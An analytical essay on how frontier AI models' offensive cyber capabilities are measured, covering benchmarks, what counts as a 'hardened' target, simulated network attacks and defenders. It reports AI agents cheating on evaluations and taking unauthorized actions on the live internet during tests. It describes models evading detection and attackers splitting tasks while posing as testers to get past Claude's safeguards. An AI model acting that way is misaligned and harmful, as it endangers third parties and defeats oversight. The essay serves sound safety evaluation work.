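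Two independent searches of the same program would let researchers estimate the share of real flaws that both missed. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found 10 of the first one's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, then the program has about 30 × 4 = 120, and the two searches together missed 60 of them. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. With AI models the estimate would probably be too low, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

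### A better model or a bigger budget

In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI tried to separate what Mythos Preview added from what was already possible. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitBench, into an index of cyber ability and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some skeptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

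These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. To measure discovery, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview but also with a surge in spending, as Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. An older model with the same budget might have produced much of the increase. Epoch AI therefore leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better than earlier models.

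In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to judge. Stenberg saw no sign in the curl scan that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year, so the easier flaws were already gone when Mythos Preview searched the code.

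The Firefox figures give some support to both sides. Wiblin points out that Mozilla's monthly fixes had already risen from about 25 to about 65 in February and March, when it used Opus 4.6 with software that organized the search. They then rose to 423 with Mythos Preview. The first increase shows that an older model could find many more flaws with a good system built around it. The second increase is larger, but Mozilla may also have searched harder.

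Anthropic published one comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that used the same number of runs for both. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. They graded the worst crash from each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, and Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also produced ten tier 5 crashes, all in fully patched software, while Opus 4.6 produced none.

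Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, according to IAPS. If the runs were about equally long, the same money would have paid for five Opus 4.6 attempts at every entry point. Five attempts would find fewer than five times as many crashes, since many would be repeats, but they might well have matched Mythos Preview, which found little more than twice as many. They would have been much less likely to match it at tier 5, because Opus 4.6 got past tier 2 only once in 7,000 runs. This fits Epoch AI's view that the advance was clearer in exploitation than in discovery.

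The security startup AISLE says that even some small models that anyone can download recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's achievements. The main objection is that recognizing a flaw in code that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

A test that shows a model only flawed code doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model flags flawed code 90% of the time and sound code 5% of the time. The model will probably pass a test on the flawed function alone. If it has to search the whole program, it will also flag about 500 sound functions, and somebody will have to check them all. A model that can write exploits can do much of that checking itself by attacking each flagged function and keeping only the attacks that work. Skill at exploitation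 therefore improves discovery too, which this kind of test also fails to measure.

AISLE has evidence that its own system can search for flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE's tools were also among those that produced the earlier fixes in curl. These cases show that other systems find some of the same flaws, but they don't show how many those systems would find or at what cost. Mythos Preview was also not the only model to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to do it with human guidance.

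A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same amount of money to search the same release. The maintainers would judge all the reports without knowing which model wrote them. This would measure discovery directly but require many hours from people who are already overloaded. Curl's team is considering leaving OSS Scanner if the findings remain so minor.

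## What counts as a hardened target

A working exploit shows that an attacker can break its target, but not how well the target was defended. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies to "hardened" targets, but its framework does not list the defenses such a target must have. The target premise is that the system under attack resembles the ones the threshold describes, so whether it holds depends on what "hardened" means.

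GPT-6 Astra is the most important test of the premise so far because it is the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's evidence included successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. But the security company Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets".

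### OpenAI's expert-led tests

People who use AI to look for vulnerabilities usually steer it by suggesting ideas, pointing it to a part of the program they know well and stopping it from pursuing dead ends. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that it barred its experts from doing any of this, because it wanted to know what the model could do alone. The experts could only supervise the runs for safety and check the results.

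Astra's task was to find unknown flaws in the target and use them to take it over. It received the target's source code, runnable copies of the target, common research tools such as debuggers, and an opening instruction that stated the goal. It worked through Codex, had web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that work under a main one.

Browsers handle web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that normally can't read the user's files or start other programs. (The sandbox in ExploitBench is a different one, which protects memory within the JavaScript engine.) An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the browser's sandbox and another to get out. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that did both. If someone opened a certain HTML file in the browser, the attacker's commands would run on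 that person's computer.

Astra first succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the mitigations in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained root access within 12 hours. OpenAI says the system was in a "hardened configuration" but doesn't say which defenses were on. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities in the exploit, but in the system card, published two days later, it wrote that Astra had found several and used one. The exploit gives root access either way, but judging the strength of the defenses requires knowing whether one flaw was enough to defeat them.

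These tests took a lot of computation. If 64 subagents worked for all 41 hours, the browser attack used about 2,600 agent-hours. The operating system attack could have used up to 768. OpenAI did not publish the actual amounts or the costs. It also did not say how many targets Astra attacked unsuccessfully. It wrote that the targets "included" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others.

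### The browser build with missing defenses

Astra's first working exploit ran commands outside the sandbox, but on a browser that was easier to attack than the one people use. An automatic grader that checked only whether commands ran outside the sandbox would have recorded a success against a hardened browser 12 hours too early.

Missing mitigations can change a result completely, as they did for Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Astra eventually got past the mitigations that had been missing, but the 12 hours don't measure how long it would take to break into the official release from the start, because by then Astra had already found the flaws and written most of an exploit.

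The correction also makes it harder to say that Astra worked "without human intervention", as the exploit condition of the Critical threshold requires. The experts gave Astra no technical ideas, but they told it to continue and to adapt what it had. If no human help is allowed after the opening instruction, as in the FreeBSD case, the attack on the official release would not count. That seems harsh, since the mistake was in the setup, not in Astra's work. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by starting again with the official release and one instruction, but it reported no such run.

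### Irregular's FrontierCyber

Irregular's main test of Astra was FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real phones, databases, web services and other systems. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge has a fixed starting position and a fixed goal, such as reading a phone's messages. Irregular doesn't tell the model where to look for a flaw, and may not know whether one exists. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag.

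Irregular can't know in advance how hard such a challenge is, so it predicts the difficulty and sorts the challenges into four bands. It considers, among other things, the programming language, how closely others have examined the code, the model's initial access, the number of steps an attack will probably need and the strength of the mitigations. The table gives the share of challenges each model solved, as reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card.

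| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Its success rate was 9 percentage points higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, but that gap could be chance. Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges in each band, but any numbers that fit its totals put the standard error of the gap at about 7 points or more. Sol's success rate was lowest on Easy challenges and highest on Hard ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that the first three difficulty bands were almost no help in predicting which challenges Sol would solve. Features that make a target hard for human hackers may not make it hard for a model.

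Irregular accepts that a prediction for a single challenge can be wrong, and recommends judging a model by its results across the whole set. It also warns that difficulty changes over time. An attack that once needed Elite skill can become routine after someone publishes the technique, and a challenge can become harder when the maintainers add defenses, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the set and at the same time.

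Mitigations are only one input to the prediction, so a challenge could be Elite because the model starts with very little access, and a heavily defended program could be in a lower band. The Elite band is therefore not a list of hardened targets. Seven failures are also too few to show much about the limits of Astra's ability.

Nor does every solved challenge mean a new zero-day, because FrontierCyber includes some old versions of software with known flaws. Irregular did not publish a breakdown, but it described three of Astra's successes with unknown flaws:

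- Database: Astra ran its own code on a widely used database server. The flaw was in several versions, including the latest, and anyone with network access to the server could have used it.
- Phone: On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app that had permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.
- Browser: Astra ran its own code in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Irregular points out that an attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox in normal use.

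The browser result is the easiest to misread. "Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a common browser" is a true description of it, but could equally describe the attack on the official release in OpenAI's test, which was a much greater achievement.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts from OpenAI and Irregular contradict each other only if both organizations use "hardened" in the same way and gave Astra a similar chance to succeed, and it is unclear whether either condition holds. Irregular does not define "fully hardened". OpenAI uses "hardened" loosely, applying it in the system card even to the JavaScript engine in ExploitBench, while noting that the engine is not a complete browser.

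The conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents and as much as 41 hours. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and FrontierCyber limits the time or the number of tokens for each attempt. Irregular did not publish the limits for Astra. If they were much tighter than OpenAI's, Astra could have failed at Irregular against the same browser that it defeated at OpenAI, regardless of what each company meant by "hardened".

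But suppose the difference is in the word. It could plausibly mean at least four things:

- Release: the target is the current official version with its default settings.
- Full mitigation: every available defense is on, including optional ones that most users leave off.
- Monitoring: people or programs are watching for an attack and can respond to it.
- Price: a working exploit for the target would earn more than a certain amount as a reward or on the market.

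The table shows whether the targets that Astra defeated were hardened under each definition.

| Definition | OpenAI: official browser | OpenAI: operating system | Irregular: database | Irregular: phone | Irregular: browser without sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| Full mitigation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Monitoring | No | No | No | No | No |
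| Price | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The release definition is the easiest to check. An examiner can download the software from its maker and compare its hash with the one the maker publishes. This check would have exposed the problem with OpenAI's first browser build before the run began. The definition also fits the danger well, because most people use software with its default settings. But a program with hardly any defenses would count as hardened as long as it was up to date, so an examiner would also need a list of products known to be well defended. Under this definition, Astra defeated hardened targets in both OpenAI's tests and Irregular's, so Irregular must mean something stricter by "fully hardened".

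The full-mitigation definition is the most natural reading of Irregular's phrase. It also removes the conflict with the browser test, because the official release has its default defenses but perhaps not every optional one. The operating system is harder to classify, because its "hardened configuration" might have included all the available defenses or only a few more than usual. Under this definition, a critic could dismiss any success by saying the target was not fully hardened, since someone can nearly always add another barrier, such as running the browser inside a virtual machine.

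Sandbox Bench uses programs like those in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says its security does not rest on these programs, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. A model that breaks into one of the programs has got through only the first layer. Whether the target counts as hardened depends on whether "target" means the program alone or also the layers around it.

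After testing Mythos Preview, AISI planned new tests that would simulate "hardened and defended environments", including some with active monitoring and staff who respond to an attack as it happens. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular reports any such defense in the tests described here. OpenAI's experts watched Astra, but they were not trying to stop it. Irregular says FrontierCyber could later include challenges in which a model must avoid setting off alarms.

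The closest evidence comes from a separate set of 22 smaller tasks, some of which test whether a model can avoid detection. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate on these evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. On tasks that test finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. Astra is therefore hardly better than Sol at evasion, the skill that matters most against a monitored target, and neither company has shown that Astra can defeat such a target. This is a strong objection to the claim that Astra can attack a well-run company's network, but a weaker objection to the browser result, since most people who open a web page have no security team watching.

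Defining hardened targets by the price of an exploit would draw on the judgment of people who write exploits for a living, and it wouldn't require a list of defenses. Astra's attack on the official browser used unknown flaws and also escaped the sandbox, so a similar exploit would probably be worth more than the $10,000 that Google pays for exploiting a known flaw in V8. But prices depend on demand as well as difficulty, and an exploit for a rare industrial controller might be very hard to write yet have few buyers. Prices would also fall if a model could write browser exploits for a few hundred dollars. Browsers would then no longer count as hardened targets, so the model's own skill would keep it from meeting the threshold. An examiner could avoid this by using prices from a fixed year before such models existed.

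AISI has since used "hardened" in another sense, to describe a network's design. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers considered likely attacks in advance, had the design reviewed for security, and did not plant a way in. Both Astra models still found one. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, first describes this network as "weakly defended" with stronger security controls, and later reports AISI's conclusion that the models can break into a "hardened" one. Both descriptions could be fair, because the network had better controls than AISI's earlier ones but nobody was defending it during the attack.

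The release definition, limited to products with a record of strong security, fits OpenAI's exploit condition best because that condition is about exploits for real software, which most users run with default settings. The monitoring definition fits the attack condition better because an attack on an organization can fail when someone notices it. OpenAI uses "hardened" in both conditions, so it may need a separate definition for each.

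### Which Critical condition the evidence supports

When OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, it explained the finding in terms close to the exploit condition, and its tests mostly address that condition. In the system card, OpenAI describes their purpose in nearly the words of that condition, as assessing whether Astra could "autonomously develop functional zero-day exploits against real hardened targets". The tests provide much less evidence about the attack condition, which requires new strategies for whole attacks. Astra received only a broad goal, as that condition also requires, but the browser attack assumed that someone would open the attacker's file, and the operating system attack assumed that the attacker already had an account. Astra did not have to choose a victim, deliver the file, move through a network or stay hidden.

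The browser exploit lets an attacker run commands on a computer, and the other exploit turns an ordinary account into root access. If both worked on the same system, an attacker could combine them to take control of the whole machine when someone opened a malicious file. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra tried to combine them, or that the browser ran on the operating system used in the other test.

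For the exploit condition, "functional" and "zero-day" have good support. Astra's exploits worked, and OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers, who can confirm whether they were new. "Many" has the weakest support, because the number of hardened targets Astra defeated could be anywhere from two to 14, depending on the definition. Only two targets in the expert-led tests fit the condition closely. The database and the phone from Irregular's tests bring the total to four. The other ten are from Sandbox Bench, where Astra broke into four of the five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of the 14 programs that read files, and one of the three proxies that control traffic leaving a network. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what defenses those ten had.

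There is little evidence about "all severity levels". Gaining root access and escaping a browser's sandbox are both serious, so Astra is clearly not limited to minor flaws, and it satisfies the phrase if that is all the phrase means. The meaning of "critical systems" is also open to dispute. A browser and an operating system are critical in the sense that very many people depend on them, but OpenAI reported no test on an industrial or military system.

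OpenAI's finding is reasonable if "many" means several and "hardened" means well-defended software in its official form. With the same exploits, the finding would be much harder to defend if OpenAI had promised in advance to require, for example, successes against seven of ten named products.

### What the experts judged after the exploit ran

Some of the most important questions about these tests arose only after an exploit had worked, and someone had to inspect the target or the record of the attempt to answer them.

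One question was whether the target was the right one. OpenAI's experts had to compare the first browser build with the finished product to notice that some mitigations were missing. They still had to decide whether the official release and the operating system were configured like the ones people use. AISI found a similar problem with Zero Energy. According to Mathur, a setup mistake had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no passwords or other login details. The models did reach the goal, but AISI had to describe the result as an attack by someone already partly inside.

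Another was how much the exploit achieved. Irregular could verify by a flag that Astra had run code in a browser's JavaScript engine, but explaining that this would not compromise a normal user took knowledge of browsers. Irregular's experts also review attempts that end without a flag. For instance, Irregular installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. If a model with access only to the phone's browser outputs the name, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

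The experts also had to decide whether Astra had done the work itself. They could see from the logs of OpenAI's tests that nobody had given it a hint, but they still had to judge whether the request to adapt the browser exploit counted as help.

Most of these judgments are easier than writing the exploit. An ordinary engineer can check a browser's build settings without being able to break into the browser. This supports the argument that people can verify the abilities of a system more skilled than they are, because the experts need to understand the target and not the attack, though they still have to think of the right questions. The person who prepared the first browser build presumably believed it was suitable, and nothing about the exploit showed that it wasn't.

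Outsiders can't repeat these judgments for the Astra tests. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the exploits work, to protect people whose systems may still have the flaws. Irregular left out technical details for the same reason. This is sensible, but readers have to trust OpenAI's description of the targets as hardened. OpenAI could publish a hash of a document that lists each target's version and settings, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview's findings, and release the document after the maintainers fix the flaws. Readers would still have to wait, but OpenAI could not change its description in the meantime.

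### Later models and moving defenses

The meaning of "hardened" is still unsettled after the later Astra models. Mowshowitz reports that Irregular saw no improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra, so Irregular's earlier finding about fully hardened targets may still hold.

Anthropic reached a different verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model with similar scores. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, or 39%, and nearly reached the maximum on ExploitBench. Astra scored 42% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of the company's cyber tiers, which requires a model to carry out cyber operations "completely and autonomously", develop new offensive capabilities and keep its access to a victim's systems as conditions change.

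The two verdicts are compatible because the companies set different requirements. A model could meet OpenAI's exploit condition by writing exploits for many well-defended programs, yet miss Anthropic's tier because it couldn't run a whole operation. The benchmark scores do not support the conclusion that Astra was far more dangerous, though a reader who compared only the labels might draw it. Mowshowitz also asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic could answer by naming in advance the operations a model would have to carry out and the defenses it would have to overcome.

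Experts have also misjudged how long defenses will last. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it. The prediction may have failed partly because the setup mistake made the network easier to attack than AISI had planned.

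Firefox is a real target that became harder to attack during 2026 while the attackers improved faster. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that Mozilla used successive Claude models to harden the browser throughout the year, and that each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Yet he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. The two searches may have differed in size, and finding flaws is easier than exploiting them. Even so, a company that calls Firefox hardened would need to give the version and the date, because the browser had fewer known weaknesses in November than in April but also faced stronger models.

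A threshold with a fixed list of products and versions would become easier to meet each month, as people publish flaws in the old versions. A threshold tied to the latest versions would change in difficulty as makers add defenses and fix the flaws that models find. A model could then meet the threshold in April and fall short in November without losing any ability. To compare models fairly, an examiner would have to run the old and new models against the same versions at the same time, as Irregular does. To judge the danger to the public, the examiner would also need to know which versions people run.

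## Simulated attacks on whole networks

OpenAI's expert-led tests required Astra to take control of only a single computer. That is usually an early step for an intruder who wants a company's research data. The intruder still has to explore the network, choose which machine to attack next, find a flaw or password that gives access to it, recover when something fails, and avoid detection throughout. Many of these steps need no exploit, because a stolen password works just as well.

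A model can have the separate skills and still fail at the whole operation. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short network-attack tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios that require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Sol succeeded 94% of the time on the short tasks but only 27% on the scenarios. Occasional slips could explain that gap, since a chain of 21 tasks, each with a 94% chance of success, would succeed about 27% of the time. But Astra never failed a short task in network attack or in finding and exploiting flaws, and its success rate on the scenarios was still 59%, so its failures must have had some other cause, such as poor planning or steps harder than those in the short tasks.

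Evaluators test whole operations on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute first adapted public CTFs and then built its own ranges, partly because CTFs represented a defender's monitoring poorly.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack is a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs behave. The stolen data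 serves as the flag.

AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes as well as how often it finishes. The average gives credit for partial progress, as ExploitBench does, but counts easy and hard steps equally. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step count whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

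"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but it has proved harder for models than The Last Ones. The number of steps depends on how the designers divide up an attack, so it is a poor measure of difficulty.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attempts took 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected better results with more tokens.

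Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the parts of the range that use ordinary office technology.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, since with so few attempts the standard error of the difference is about 21 percentage points. The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

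The ranges had no active defenders, they lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In July its ranges still had the same gaps.

Without a penalty for alarms, a model has no reason to avoid setting them off. If it reaches the database after scanning every machine at full speed, an examiner can't tell whether it could have worked slowly and carefully enough to get there without triggering any.

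### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a better-protected network, the one that AISI had expected to withstand attacks through 2026. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, to represent a business that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Windows machines belong to three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own user accounts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software automatically looks for signs of attack on individual machines.

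The model had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account for the research group. Windows computes this 128-bit value from the password, and on many Windows networks anyone who has the hash can log in without the password. So the hash serves as a flag and is also something a real attacker would want.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
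| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, such a streak would happen less than one time in 20. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

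Zero Energy provides evidence about the attack condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, the one that requires "end-to-end novel strategies". The Astra models received only their objective. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Whether this amounts to new strategies or only new techniques is still a matter of judgment.

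The attacks left out the beginning and end of a real intrusion. The setup mistake that put the models partly inside the network was a misconfigured router, which let them disguise their connections as internal ones. They could therefore reach the servers that manage user accounts without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. Each run ended with the hash, before the model had to find the research data, copy it out or keep its access. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside it.

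Like any flag, the hash could not show how a model had obtained it, so the score alone would not have exposed the router problem. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the means premise needs as much care on a range as in a CTF. A range may also fail to contain the model. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, but in July it gave agents on two other ranges internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, those agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, aimed at real people and organizations.

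Some of the range's other features made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login details from a machine's memory, because it worked poorly in the simulation.

Other features may have made the attack harder. The network had no real users to reuse passwords or open malicious files, and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in most companies. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, noted that the network may be more secure than many live company networks. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

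### Ranges with live defenders

Nobody was responding to alerts on Zero Energy. When AISI announced those results, it does not appear to have published any from the defended ranges it had planned in April.

Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and their collaborators have tested AI attackers against AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on ranges without defenders, and 0% to 55% of the time on ranges with them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) describe the same result as a reduction *by* 0% to 55%, which would be a much weaker effect. The original wording fits the detailed results better. In a simulated military network, a defender running on Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, and the attacker captured none of the 15 machines. In a company network, the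 defender only limited the damage. The intrusion took three times as long as without a defender, and the attacker captured 45% fewer machines.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues ran 20 more experiments, all with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. They instructed it to imitate five known state-backed hacking groups in turn, on a company network and a military one. The attacker faced a defender running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. The defender first had 30 minutes alone on the network to change passwords and tighten firewalls. It then watched logs and alerts for about five and a half hours while the attacker worked. During that time it could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services.

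The researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker gained control of the network's central accounts or spread to at least three machines. By this rule, the attacker succeeded in all ten experiments on the company network and none of the ten on the military network. Neither the group it imitated nor the model defending the network changed the outcome, so the experiments are closer to two data points, one for each network, than to 20.

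It is hard to say how much the defenders contributed to the military result. Balassone and colleagues report that an unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range completely, compared with 4 hours for a company range. They argue that more time would not have helped the attackers in the new experiments, who had run out of promising routes and were repeatedly scanning the same machines. But every experiment included a defender, so nobody knows how far the attackers would have got in the same five and a half hours without one.

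Adding defenses also gave the attacker new opportunities. In 8 of the 10 experiments on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, which the defender used to manage the machines, and sent its own commands through it. A range without such tools may therefore lack some ways in as well as some obstacles.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also found that every successful move from one machine to another relied on login credentials. If Astra moves between machines in the same way, the absence of Credential Guard may have helped it considerably on Zero Energy. But Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than Astra, beat a live defender ten times on the company network, so having a defender does not by itself make a network safe from current models.

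### Measuring stealth

An examiner who knows nothing about the defender can still check whether an attacker reached its goal. But whether the attacker escaped notice depends on who was watching and with what tools, so the target premise has to cover the defender as well as the software.

The same AI agents can look stealthy or careless depending on which detection system monitors them. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's tests of models on a copy of its own cloud research platform, which held no real data but had the same monitoring as the original. A model starting with an ordinary researcher's access found a five-step route to other users' data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other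 accounts' credentials.

Detection time can vary just as widely. On the company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender running on alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, ten times faster than the one running on Opus 4.6.

The quality of the detector matters more in longer attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of raising an alert that someone acts on. The attacker would finish unnoticed about 72% of the time. A better detector that raised the chance to 5% per step would reduce that to 19%, even though the attacker's skill had not changed.

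Astra did hardly better than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks. These tasks measure stealth only against the detectors they include, which Irregular did not describe in its results. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and never failed one outside the evasion category, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. Its success rate on long scenarios was more than twice Sol's, which suggests that general skill at running an operation can improve a great deal without much improvement in hiding it. Neither the evasion score nor the long-scenario score can predict how often Astra would escape notice at a particular company.

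An examiner could make stealth easier to verify by specifying the defense in advance, including the monitoring product, its version and settings, and how long a responder takes to act on an alert. Running the attack would show whether the model reaches its goal before the responder cuts it off. Repeating the test against several defenses, from weak to strong, would show what level of defense the model can beat. Human defenders are harder to standardize because a team that has seen the attack once will recognize it the next time.

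The time a model needs would matter in such a test, because every successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A team that spotted the intrusion at the start and shut the model out within five hours would have stopped every one of those runs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The models did not face such a team, so the results don't show whether it would have spotted the intrusion.

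## Real attack campaigns and the AI's share in them

On a cyber range, the examiner knows which model attacked, what instructions it had and how often it failed, but has to guess how closely the network resembles a real one. A real intrusion removes that uncertainty, but outsiders usually don't know which model the attackers used, how much people directed it, whether the method was new or how many other victims the attackers tried first. Often only the attackers or the company that runs the model have this information.

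### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to hackers backed by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

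The attackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. The attackers claimed to work for security firms testing defenses, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude explored networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take.

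Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At its peak the operation sent Claude thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

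The speed is strong evidence that nobody was writing the requests one by one. It is weaker evidence of Claude's share, because the attackers' software kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Anthropic's figure compares AI with people and doesn't separate Claude's choices from the software's fixed rules.

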